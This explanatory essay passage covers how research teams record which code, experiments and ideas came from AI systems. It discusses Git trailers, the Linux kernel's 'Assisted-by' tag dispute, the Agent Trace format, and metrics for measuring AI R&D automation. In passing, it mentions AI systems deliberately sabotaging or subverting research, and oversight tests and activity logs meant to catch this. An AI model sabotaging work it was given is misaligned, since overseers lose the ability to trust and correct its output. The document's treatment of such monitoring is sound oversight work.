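# Recording which code, experiments and ideas in research came from AI systems

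## What a provenance record is and why AI laboratories might keep one

A provenance record shows who or what made an artefact, when, from what inputs and by what steps. Museums keep such records for paintings, and software projects keep them for code. Research teams have a new reason to keep them, because AI systems write much of their code, draft experiments and sometimes supply ideas, and the finished work rarely shows which parts came from AI.

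The need for provenance records is most pressing at the companies that build AI, where AI systems take part in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report found that the leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), far more than he could have made himself. It is not obvious who should be recorded as the author of those environments. Toner and colleagues call the work "complex mixtures of contributions from human researchers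 and AI systems", and for simplicity they do not try to separate the places where AI helps a researcher from those where it replaces one, which a provenance record attempts to do.

### One change, from a chat to merged code

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An AI system can contribute to every stage.

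During a researcher's training run, the model's error jumps every few hours, then settles. She describes this to an AI chat system and says the jumps seem to follow batches of very long documents. The system lists half a dozen possible causes. She dismisses most of them and mentions that a colleague once tried capping the size of each update to the model, with little success. The system proposes a cap that tightens as the documents get longer.

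It is hard to say whose idea that is, because she noticed the pattern, the colleague supplied the cap, and the system combined the two. A transcript, if anyone keeps one, shows the order in which the words appeared, but not whether she was already close to the same idea. An AI system might also help choose this idea over forty others that need the same computers. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

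She then hands the idea to a coding agent, an AI system that uses tools to read, write and run code over many steps. The agent plans to train three small models with the new cap and three without. She adds three more with the colleague's old fixed cap, because without them nobody could tell whether document length matters. The agent writes the code, launches the runs and restarts one that crashes overnight. Another AI system draws the charts. She distrusts one chart and asks for a rerun. Less visibly, an AI system may well have helped select the text on which all nine models trained, since laboratories use language models at massive scale to filter training data, as Toner and colleagues describe.

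The cap works. The agent writes forty lines for the laboratory's main codebase, and the researcher deletes ten and rewrites six. A reviewer asks for a test, and the agent writes one. The team then accepts the change into the shared codebase, which makes it merged code.

This story illustrates three terms. *Origination* means being the first source of a piece of code, an experiment design or an idea. The agent originated the forty lines and the researcher originated the comparison with the fixed cap, but the idea itself may have no single originator. *Contribution* is broader and covers any part in producing a result, including selecting, testing, correcting and integrating. *Mixed authorship* means that a person and an AI system have both written or altered something, as with the thirty lines that survive.

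*Counterfactual value* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contributor:

counterfactual value of X = (outcome with X) − (outcome without X)

Knowing who or what originated a contribution doesn't show how much it mattered. If the researcher would have thought of the same cap two weeks later, the chat system's suggestion saved two weeks. The overnight restart was trivial housekeeping, but if it saved the one run whose results persuaded everybody, and nobody would have repeated that run, the whole improvement depended on it.

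Counterfactual values also do not generally add up to the total. Suppose the cap cuts the cost of training by 2%. If the researcher's observation and the system's suggestion were both indispensable, removing either one loses the full 2%, so the two values sum to 4%. If either would have been enough alone, removing one loses nothing, so each has a value of zero. A chart that divides an improvement between people and AI systems may therefore be reasonable as a measure of effort or lines typed, but it cannot in general show counterfactual value. The value of an AI system's contribution can also vary greatly depending on whether the alternative is no AI system, last year's model or a human assistant.

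### What Git keeps of the story

Most software projects store their history in Git, a version-control system, and most attempts to label AI-written code build on it. Git stores this history as *commits*, each a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message.

A *trailer* is a line at the end of a Git commit message with a key, a colon and a value. The example in Git's documentation is "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and an e-mail address. A team can configure Git to add trailers automatically, so labelling AI help requires no new software. But Git recognises a trailer only by its form and position, and cannot check whether the value is true.

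The command *git blame* prints, beside each line of a file, the commit and author that last modified it. If the agent committed its work under its own name, the command would show the agent beside twenty-four of the surviving lines and the researcher beside the six she rewrote, even if she only renamed a variable in them. If the agent worked under her account, her name would appear beside all thirty. The ten lines she deleted would not appear in either case, because, according to Git's documentation, the output carries no information about deleted or replaced lines. Deleting them may have been the most useful thing she did. A separate Git search through past changes can find when a snippet entered or left a file, provided the commits still exist.

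Teams often don't keep separate commits. On GitHub, a service that hosts Git projects, a developer proposes changes as a pull request, and a team can choose to *squash* its commits into one when merging it. This keeps the history tidy, but GitHub lists as a disadvantage the loss of information about when specific changes were made and who authored the squashed commits. If the cap took seven commits, four by the agent and three by the researcher, the main branch would receive only one, and *git blame* would attribute all thirty lines to it. The chat, the experiment plan and the rerun were never in Git.

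### Why a safety threshold needs this evidence

These gaps matter more for safety than for assigning credit. Toner and colleagues describe two worries about automating AI R&D: people would understand and control less of the research, and faster progress would leave less time to respond to what it produces. Several developers have accordingly included AI-driven research in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which capabilities would call for stronger precautions.

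Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has the most explicit test. Anthropic will treat its AI R&D threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met on "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Progress in aggregate AI capabilities runs at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions.
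- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each increase threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress. The earlier wording could mean either, but in April Anthropic (2026) settled on aggregate progress.

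A company can estimate the rate of progress from benchmark scores without knowing who wrote the code, but those scores don't identify the cause. A provenance record would help, though how much would depend on what it showed. A record showing that AI systems had done almost nothing would be strong evidence against AI as the cause. If they had written nearly everything, the company would still have to ask how much more slowly its staff would have progressed without them.

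These judgements are already hard to make. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out an earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, after the evaluation nonprofit METR had examined Anthropic's internal data, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

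Other developers face versions of the same problem. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework as it stood in early 2026, which set the "High" level for AI self-improvement at an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' position in 2024. Stating the comparison helps, but someone still has to estimate the counterfactual.

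### Fourteen metrics, and which of them need a record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could use to measure the extent of AI R&D automation and its effects on progress and oversight, grouped by how a company would collect the data. They raise the need to track which portions of an output are AI-generated for only one metric, defects in AI-generated work. The other entries in the right-hand column follow from what each metric counts.

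| Group | Metrics | Need for a provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on R&D tasks; that performance against people and human-AI teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; evaluations of misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in compute efficiency | None to calculate them; useful for explaining the efficiency gains |
| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | None to run the surveys; useful for checking answers about decisions |
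| Operational | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI systems subvert R&D | Essential for defects; logs of AI actions for incidents; none for time |
| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance; distribution of compute; compute's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Mostly none; needed if commits serve as a measure of performance |

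The defect metric shows what such a record would have to hold. For a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests and analyses of experimental data, a company would note whether a person reviewed the output, how much AI helped with the review, what was wrong, how serious it was and when the fault was found. It would then report the proportion of outputs with defects and the time taken to find them. It is unclear whether a fault in the new cap would count as a defect in an "AI-generated output" if it lay in one of the six lines the researcher rewrote. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs will be part human and part AI, and rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate. They add that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, which would make AI work appear to have fewer defects than it does.

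A company can measure compute efficiency by calculating how much less computing power it needs this year to reach last year's score, but the figure does not distinguish between the possible causes of the gain. For performance, Chan and colleagues suggest the number of code commits as one possible measure of a researcher's output, but without labels the count would also include whatever her AI agents committed under her account.

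Some indicators in Toner and colleagues would require more than any of the 14. One is the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. Another is the ratio of computing power used for mainly human-designed experiments to that used for mainly AI-designed ones. Both require a record of who designed what and a judgement about the mixed cases, which are likely to be the majority.

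Chan and colleagues do not think any single metric is enough. Compute's share of spending, for example, rises if AI systems replace staff, but also if the company pays for a larger training run. They want the metrics read together, because growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-generated work are growing too. Even a full set could mislead if one human task, such as setting the direction of research, slows all the rest. The metrics could then show heavy automation with little acceleration, and barely change when AI takes over that task and progress speeds up sharply.

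They also do not think everything should be public. They rate the data on high-stakes decisions and on compute as highly sensitive, and suggest that some metrics go only to outside auditors or key government decision makers. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Toner and colleagues raise the idea of a similar arrangement, with detailed reporting for government and general reporting for the public, but caution that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded in their existing informal sharing.

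### Faults, credit and the effect on progress

A provenance record can serve at least three purposes, and much confusion comes from using a record made for one purpose to answer a question about another.

Suppose that three months after the merge the new cap mishandles empty documents and ruins an expensive run. The laboratory now wants *accountability for faults*. It needs to know which lines failed, which version of which model wrote them (so that it can look for the same mistake elsewhere), what instructions the agent had, and who approved the change. A detailed log attached to the lines of code would provide this information. It hardly matters whose idea the cap was. Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state mainly serves this purpose. Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI systems search them for security threats, worrying behaviour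 by human or AI insiders, and training data at odds with its published principles for its models.

If the team writes a paper about the cap, it has to assign *credit*. The log of lines is nearly useless for this, because the person who deserves the most credit may have typed none of them. The chat transcript, the colleague's memory of the earlier attempt and the researcher's reasons for adding the third comparison are better evidence. Someone has to weigh these against each other, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.

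*Estimating AI's effect on progress* requires knowing what would have happened without AI, which a provenance record doesn't show. The log entry for the agent's forty lines is the same whether the researcher would have written them in an hour or never. A tally of merged code also leaves out the ways AI slows research, such as an afternoon spent checking a plausible but broken patch that nobody merged. Better evidence may come from experiments that need no provenance record. One of the experimental metrics in Chan and colleagues compares people alone, AI systems alone and mixed teams on the same tasks, so it shows how people perform without AI. Such experiments are less realistic, since tasks that fit into them are usually cleaner and shorter than real research.

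The purpose of a record can also affect what people put in it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's part in important decisions, and that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which could well lead them to overstate automation instead. Automatic logging gives individual researchers less discretion over the record, but the company still decides what to log and who may see it.

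## The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" label on commits

The simplest provenance record for AI-written code is a single trailer in a commit message. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted such a trailer in early 2026 and agreed in October to abandon it. Contributors e-mail their changes to public mailing lists as *patches*, and the *maintainer* of the relevant part of the code, or *subsystem*, decides whether to apply them. The developers argued about the trailer on the same lists, so most of their reasons are on record.

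### The tag and the signature

The rule shipped with Linux 7.0, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. Contributions made with AI help should carry a trailer (kernel developers usually call it a *tag*) of this form:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The first two fields identify the AI tool and the exact model. The optional fields list specialised analysis programs such as coccinelle, which finds and rewrites patterns in C code. Contributors leave out basic tools like editors, compilers and Git. The label's stated purpose is to track "the evolving role of AI in the development process".

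Under the same rule, AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by:", a much older tag with a legal meaning. Contributors who add it certify the *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a short statement that they wrote the change, or adapted it from suitably licensed work, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence. They can also certify that they are passing on, unaltered, a patch that someone else has already certified. A patch that passes through several people therefore collects a chain of sign-offs, each from a person who can be held responsible for it.

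Only a person can certify this, because it is a promise about legal rights, and an AI agent has no legal standing to make one or to answer for it if it is false. An agent is also poorly placed to know whether a function it has just produced closely copies someone else's code. The human submitter therefore has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add a sign-off and take full responsibility. Because the submitter need not have written any of the code, the sign-off shows who is accountable for it but not where it came from. The Assisted-by tag was meant to fill that gap.

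### What one commit message preserves

This commit message is invented, except that its Assisted-by line is the documentation's own example:

```
net: examplenic: free receive buffers if probe fails

The driver allocates its receive buffers before it requests
an interrupt, and never frees them if that request fails.
Free them on the error path.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
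Signed-off-by: Ana Example <ana@example.org>
```

Someone who finds this commit five years later learns that Ana Example vouched for the change and said she used a particular Claude model and two analysis programs.

The reader can't tell from the tag what the model did. It might have found the leak, written the fix, drafted the three-line explanation, or done all three while Ana watched. She might have rewritten its fix completely or not read it. The tag covers the whole commit, so it records only whether a model helped, not how the work was divided. Linking individual lines to the conversation behind them takes a different kind of record, such as Agent Trace. The tag also doesn't show how much difference the model made compared with Ana working without it.

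A few words of ordinary prose can record a division of labour that would not fit in the official tag. In October Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, put a set of experimental patches in his own repository. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, he wrote in the description that an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, had written the code and test programs, done the review and produced the first draft of the text under his direction.

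### From a surprise patch to Linux 7.0

The debate started in June 2025, when Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, described in a talk how he had used a language model to generate a kernel patch that carried no label. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that summer that this surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. David Alan Gilbert then proposed a "Generated-by" tag. Levin posted a rival proposal with guidelines for coding assistants, and one of its sample commits credited a Claude model under "Co-developed-by:", a tag otherwise used for human co-authors.

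Jakub Kicinski objected immediately, in an exchange that Gilbert (2025) quoted in his reply. Kicinski thought AI use mattered only while people were reviewing a patch, and that a product name left in the permanent history was "just free advertising". He suggested putting the label below a line of three hyphens in the e-mail, where Git drops notes when a maintainer applies the patch. The same objection came up again a year later.

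By November Levin's draft had moved to "Assisted-by" and required AI agents to add it, as Geert Uytterhoeven's reply on the list (2025) shows. One developer asked whether the model version was necessary. The 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of about thirty kernel developers, discussed the wider policy in Tokyo, and in December Levin posted a patch "per the consensus reached" there. He first put the text in the kernel's README file. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation and also writes for LWN, worried that it would grow to dominate a file meant for humans, so Levin moved it to its own page. Corbet said he would apply the new version if nobody objected, and nobody did. Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, by which time the instruction that agents "must" add the label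 had been softened to "should".

Torvalds had already given a reason to doubt that the tag would work. When another developer wanted the document to address "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made submissions, Torvalds replied in January that documentation could never fix the problem because people who send slop don't label their patches.

In March, Bart Van Assche (2026) pointed out on the mailing list that checkpatch, the kernel's script for checking patches for errors of form, flagged the tag. Levin's patch for the script (2026) made it accept any text with a colon in the middle, such as "Claude:claude-3-opus", even if the text doesn't name an AI tool. The script probably couldn't check much more, since it has access only to the finished patch.

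### What the tag was for

The dispute of July 2026 began because Jori Koolstra followed the documentation and added a model name to some clean-up commits. On 1 July, Christian Brauner (2026), another kernel developer, posted a patch titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He complained that Git history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies, and he saw no benefit in knowing which model was used. He also argued that most people outside the core group of contributors weren't disclosing their AI use anyway. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, but offered "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) as a compromise.

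Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for naming models. Developers could find the commits that a model might have tainted if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if it proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not guess whether either would ever prove useful. Both are real uses for a provenance record, but "Assisted-by: LLM" would not support either, because a search would return every labelled commit regardless of the model. Both also need nearly everyone to comply. A list that omits most of the possibly tainted commits could be worse than no list if people treat it as complete.

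Model names also caused a practical difficulty. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in a reply by Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public. This would apply to staff at an AI laboratory who use an internal model to contribute to the kernel.

David Hildenbrand (2026) thought the degree of AI use was more relevant. If he told a model exactly what to do and would have typed the same thing himself, he thought a tag was as unhelpful as crediting his text editor. He suggested adding short comments after the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does", though people would have to be unusually candid to use the last one. The "translate commit message" comment comes close to stating the AI's counterfactual value, because a reader can infer that the code would have been the same without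 AI.

Laurent Pinchart (2026) saw little value in the trailer but wanted contributors to disclose AI help in the cover letter, the e-mail that introduces a series of patches, or below the three hyphens. He cited the policy of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, which requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids trailers that attribute work to an AI tool. Carlos Maiolino (2026) quoted with approval the policy of systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines. That policy forbids crediting AI tools in any way that suggests ownership and asks contributors to do the thinking and planning before they use one.

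The various proposals would leave quite different things behind for a later reader:

| Form of disclosure | Source | What remains in Git history |
|---|---|---|
| `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` | The rule in Linux 7.0 | The tool and model |
| `Assisted-by: LLM` | Brauner | The use of some language model |
| `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases` | Hildenbrand | The task, in the contributor's words |
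| `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | Konstantin Ryabitsev, later in July | The kinds of task |
| A note in the cover letter or below the hyphens | Pinchart | Nothing |

Ryabitsev found it fairly easy to teach his agent to write the bracketed list itself, which would save effort and might make the labels more consistent. The word "design" in a label would also show that AI helped with an idea, which Git rarely records, though it wouldn't show who came up with which part.

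### The case for keeping it

On 2 July Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, disagreed in an exchange preserved in Koolstra (2026). He said that the answer to the first objection was to get people to follow the rule, and that if the advertising was a problem, a name could be made up. He wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. If a contributor lied when asked, he said, "that's on them".

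This is a sensible use, and it requires a much less complete record than Corbet's two reasons do. If a label is missing, Kroah-Hartman loses one signal on one patch, but any later search for tainted code that relies on the labels will miss that patch. He had no interest in statistics and did not mind what the wording was. In a later message he added that some people might want to show off their model, while some companies refuse to let the model's name appear.

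But a signal for reviewers doesn't obviously need to be permanent. Layton suggested that the cover letter could give this information with more nuance. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that a standard tag is much clearer than a vague paragraph because a maintainer can see it at once and search for it.

Boris Burkov (2026) then asked what level of help should count. He listed seven:

1. a model writes the whole patch from one request;
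2. a model writes it and the contributor carefully checks every line;
3. a model helps explore possible designs, and the contributor writes the code;
4. a model helps debug or reproduce a problem, and the contributor writes the fix;
5. a model reviews a patch that the contributor wrote;
6. a model helps research some existing code;
7. the contributor learns something from the AI summary above a Google search.

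Burkov tagged patches at the first two levels. He had not been tagging levels three to five, since that would cover practically every patch and make the distinction meaningless, and he hoped most people would agree that the last two levels needed no tag. Any count of labelled patches depends on which levels are tagged. If two of ten patches are at the first two levels, five at the next three and three at the last two, the labelled share is 20% on Burkov's reading and 70% if levels three to five also count. Burkov's reading also omits design and debugging, where an AI system may have supplied the idea.

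The fifth level became more awkward in August, when Kicinski reported that he had secured a budget to use Meta's language models on kernel patches, with several frontier models checking each one, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). If an AI review counts as assistance, every patch that passes through such a system is AI-assisted, even if its author didn't use AI.

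In his reply to Hildenbrand, Brauner proposed dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting maintainers who wanted detailed labels require them in their own subsystem's guidelines. Hildenbrand preferred one very simple rule for the whole kernel or none. He agreed that nobody could enforce disclosure, but said it was still easy to catch people using AI irresponsibly, which was what mattered to him. Brauner's plan would have suited reviewers, who know their own subsystem's rules, but it would have made the kernel's full commit history harder to interpret, because a missing tag would mean different things in different directories.

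On 22 July Corbet circulated Brauner's simplified version again to see whether there was consensus. He noted that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags out of patches before applying them, and asked whether removing the model names would be enough to stop this. Stripping the tags can keep a disclosure out of Git even when the contributor made it correctly. By August the development version of the Linux kernel documentation had changed the format to "Assisted-by: LLM". It also had a new procedure for AI assistants that find and fix bugs, which required them to add the tag, leave out the sign-off, and never send anything themselves.

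### How the matter ended

The compromise lasted about two months. On 8 October 2026 the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to deprecate the tag, and the next day Levin, who had written the rule, posted a patch to remove it. Linux Stans gives the fullest account, drawing on LWN's report from the summit. LWN had counted 18,533 non-merge commits in the development cycle for Linux 7.3, of which 1,884, or about 10%, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models.

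Some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew it but did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using AI tools and worried that a mandatory tag might discourage them from using the tools at all. Corbet repeated his July argument that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. If Airlie's guess is roughly right, that tag would be needed less often than "Assisted-by".

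Pinchart objected to removing the tag without another way to require disclosure. He expected submitters to push back when a maintainer asked about AI. He also argued that a rule can be useful even if nobody can enforce it, because people learn from it what a project expects, even if some of them cheat. Torvalds replied on 13 October, sarcastically suggesting that Pinchart give up compilers and text editors too. He argued that the kernel project should not forbid tools and should expect people to understand what they submit.

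This reply dealt better with bans than with disclosure, which Pinchart had asked for. Maintainers still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, however, and the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter. The sign-off rule stayed in place. The removal patch seems to have still been under discussion in mid-month, when Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described it as a proposal, though Hackaday thought it certain to go ahead.

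The outcome makes sense if the main purpose is to review patches one at a time. But the purpose given in the documentation was to study AI's part in kernel development, and the outcome makes that harder. The cover letters will remain in the public mailing-list archives, but researchers will have to match them to commits and interpret free text, and many single patches have no cover letter.

### What a count of labels measures

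Some coding agents add a trailer to their commits by default, and users can switch it off. This default removes the effort that deterred some kernel contributors, but it makes any count of labels depend on software settings. The trailer normally appears only if the agent makes the commit itself. If a person commits the agent's edits by hand or pastes in code from a chat window, the commit may have no label.

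Suppose a survey searches public repositories for these trailers and finds them on 4.5% of commits. If wrongly applied labels are rare, then:

labelled share = (share of commits made with AI help) × (share of those that still carry a label)

The 4.5% could mean that AI helped with 5% of commits and 90% of those kept their labels, or that AI helped with 45% and only 10% kept them. Because the survey can't distinguish between these cases, the figure is best read as a rough minimum for the share of public commits that AI helped with. It excludes private code, where AI companies do most of their own work. It also measures commits rather than lines, so correcting one spelling mistake can count as much as adding a thousand lines.

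If Airlie's guess of 90% held for commits as well as contributors, only about one in nine AI-assisted commits carried the tag. If those contributors used AI for just half of their commits, the figure would still be below one in four. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because Airlie was guessing in a meeting, but even if the guess were far off, most of the AI-assisted work would be unlabelled.

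Changes in the share of tagged commits are also an unreliable measure of changes in AI use. In July Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and the share for 7.3 was about twice that. AI use may well have doubled, but people could also have become more willing to comply with the rule, either because the July argument drew attention to it or because the request for model names was removed from the documentation. If an agent's developer changed its default setting, the number of tagged commits could also rise or fall sharply overnight without any change in how programmers worked.

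Squashing also distorts the share of commits that carry a label. The agent made four of the seven commits behind the training change in the previous section, so 57% might carry a label before the squash. Afterwards there is one commit, and the share is either 100% or zero, depending on whether the combined message keeps the trailer.

The volume of commits can suggest AI use without relying on labels, but volume also has other causes. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the period for submitting changes to Linux 7.4 brought in an exceptionally large number of commits, and that Torvalds thought AI might not be the whole explanation. Developers may also have hurried to submit their work because they expected 7.4 to be a long-term support release, which receives fixes for years.

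Missing labels are most harmful when someone compares AI work with human work. If 900 of 1,000 commits had AI help but only 100 of those were labelled, an analyst who treated the 900 unlabelled commits as human work would have a comparison group in which 800 commits, or 89%, were AI-assisted. Even if AI-assisted code had twice as many defects as human code, the two groups would have nearly the same defect rate. The labelled commits are also unlikely to be typical, because people who read and follow the labelling rules probably check their code more carefully too. The defect metric that Chan and colleagues propose would have the same problems if a company relied on voluntary labels.

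A laboratory has more control than the kernel's maintainers. It can make its own agents add the label, stop staff from turning this off, and check a sample of commits against its server logs to estimate how many labels are missing.

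## Agent Trace: linking lines of code to the AI conversation behind them

A label on a commit shows at most that an AI system helped somewhere in it. A *trace record* links particular lines of code to the tool, model and conversation that produced them. If the new cap on training updates ruins a run three months after the merge, an engineer could use the trace record to find which model wrote the faulty line and what instructions it had. Software writes the record while the agent works, so nobody has to remember to add it or feel embarrassed about adding it.

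The main attempt at a common format is *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification that Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, published for comment in January. It defines what a record should contain and leaves others to build the software. Any compliant tool should be able to read and write records for whole files or single lines, and people should be able to read them without special software. Companies may add their own fields.

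The draft also lists what it will not cover, including legal ownership, the training data behind a model's output and the quality of the code. Kernel developers who worry that a court might rule against a model on copyright could use trace records to find the lines that model wrote, but they would need another way to find out whether those lines copied anything.

### What a record contains

This invented record describes ten lines written by a coding agent:

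```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7b0c6c1e-3f52-4d0e-9a53-2f1f0f6f8c11",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:15:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "4e1d09b7c2a86f35d01e7b94ac5f283610de97bc"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "2.1" },
  "files": [ {
    "path": "train/update_cap.py",
    "conversations": [ {
      "url": "example-agent://conversations/812",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example-lab/model-5" },
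      "ranges": [ {
        "start_line": 21,
        "end_line": 30,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c0e91d7"
      } ]
    } ]
  } ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the Agent Trace format | Yes |
| `id` | A unique identifier for this record | Yes |
| `timestamp` | When the tool made the record | Yes |
| `vcs` | The version-control system and the revision (in Git, the commit's 40-character identifier) | No |
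| `tool` | The program that made the record | No |
| `path` | The file, starting from the top folder of the repository | Yes |
| `url` | Where to look up the conversation | No |
| `contributor` | The type of contributor and, optionally, the model | No |
| `start_line`, `end_line` | The first and last lines of the range | Yes |
| `content_hash` | A short fingerprint calculated from the text of the range, for finding it again if it moves | No |

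The line numbers refer to the file at the recorded revision. To trace a line in the current file, an engineer runs *git blame* to find the commit that last changed it, looks up the trace record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. One conversation can have many ranges, and a range can name a different contributor from the rest of its conversation, for cases where one agent hands over to another.

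Because so many fields are optional, a valid record can be nearly useless. The shortest example in the draft has no revision, model or conversation link, and shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. After the next edit to that file, nobody could be sure which fifty lines AI had written. A laboratory that wanted to trace faults would have to require its own tools to fill in several of the optional fields.

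The draft has four contributor types. "Human" means a developer wrote the code directly, and "ai" means an AI system generated it. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI system edited. "Unknown" means nobody can determine the origin. This last type improves on commit labels, which leave undisclosed AI work looking like human work. "Mixed" is less informative because it applies equally to a renamed variable and a nearly complete rewrite, and does not show whether the person or the AI system wrote the first version.

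Cursor leaves some of the hardest decisions to tool builders. The draft does not specify where to store records, or how to handle them when developers merge commits or *rebase* them (replay them on a different starting point). If an agent writes a script that generates code, the draft counts that code as the agent's work but leaves the tool to detect it, perhaps by comparing the files before and after the script runs. One example gives a "confidence" of 0.95 without explaining what the number measures.

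The draft's formal rules mistakenly require a version number in two parts, such as "1.0". Its examples use "0.1.0", so a strict checking program would reject the examples. The mistake was still there in late November 2026, which suggests that few people were checking their records strictly.

### From an edit to a commit

Most tools capture edits with a *hook*, a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment. The process has four steps:

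1. The agent edits a file. Its software then runs the hook and passes it the file's path, an identifier for the session and, in some agents, the changed lines.
2. The hook turns these details into a trace record and adds it to a log on the programmer's computer.
3. When someone commits the work, the tool compares the committed text with the logged edits and decides which lines came from the agent.
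4. The tool stores the result where others can find it, for example in a *Git note*, a piece of text attached to a commit without changing the commit itself.

The matching step is necessary because the commit doesn't exist yet when the agent makes the edit. A simple hook that looks up the current Git revision gets the previous commit, which doesn't contain the new code.

Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) describes a trial that avoided this problem with Jujutsu, a newer version-control system. Jujutsu treats unfinished work as part of a change that already has an identifier, and the change keeps that identifier after a rebase. But folding one change into another leaves the first one's records pointing to a change that no longer exists, and if a developer splits a change in two, the draft doesn't specify which half keeps the records.

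In one of the trial's tests, an agent wrote lines 1 to 6 of a file and a person then added a function on lines 8 to 11. The viewer correctly marked only the first six lines as AI-written. If the person had instead inserted code among the agent's lines, some of those lines would have moved outside the recorded range, which nothing updates afterwards. The content hash is meant to solve this problem, but according to Classmethod, the example code that Cursor supplies with the draft did not produce one. In another test, the agent created a file and then extended it. The two records covered lines 1 to 5 and lines 5 to 9, so both included line 5.

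The trial also showed how a record could name the wrong model. The agent did not pass the model's name to the hook, so the demonstration script used a hard-coded name. The session transcript contained the correct name, but a team that didn't read it from there would keep recording the old model after an upgrade. A search for code written by a faulty model would then return the wrong lines.

*agent-trace CLI*, an independent program built on the draft, matches lines by their text instead of their position. It calculates a fingerprint for each line the agent touches, then compares these with the fingerprints of the changed lines when someone commits. If it has no record for a commit, it reports the lines as unknown. Separate fingerprints for each line are more robust than Agent Trace's single fingerprint for a whole range, because changing one character in a ten-line range would stop all ten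 lines from matching. Very common lines, such as a closing bracket, could still produce false matches because a person and an agent would type them identically.

Storing the result in Git notes keeps it out of commit messages, which would address some of the kernel developers' complaints about advertising. But each note is attached to a single commit. A rebase or squash creates a new commit, which has no record unless a tool copies the note across. Git also doesn't send or fetch notes unless someone configures it to.

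### How Git AI follows a line

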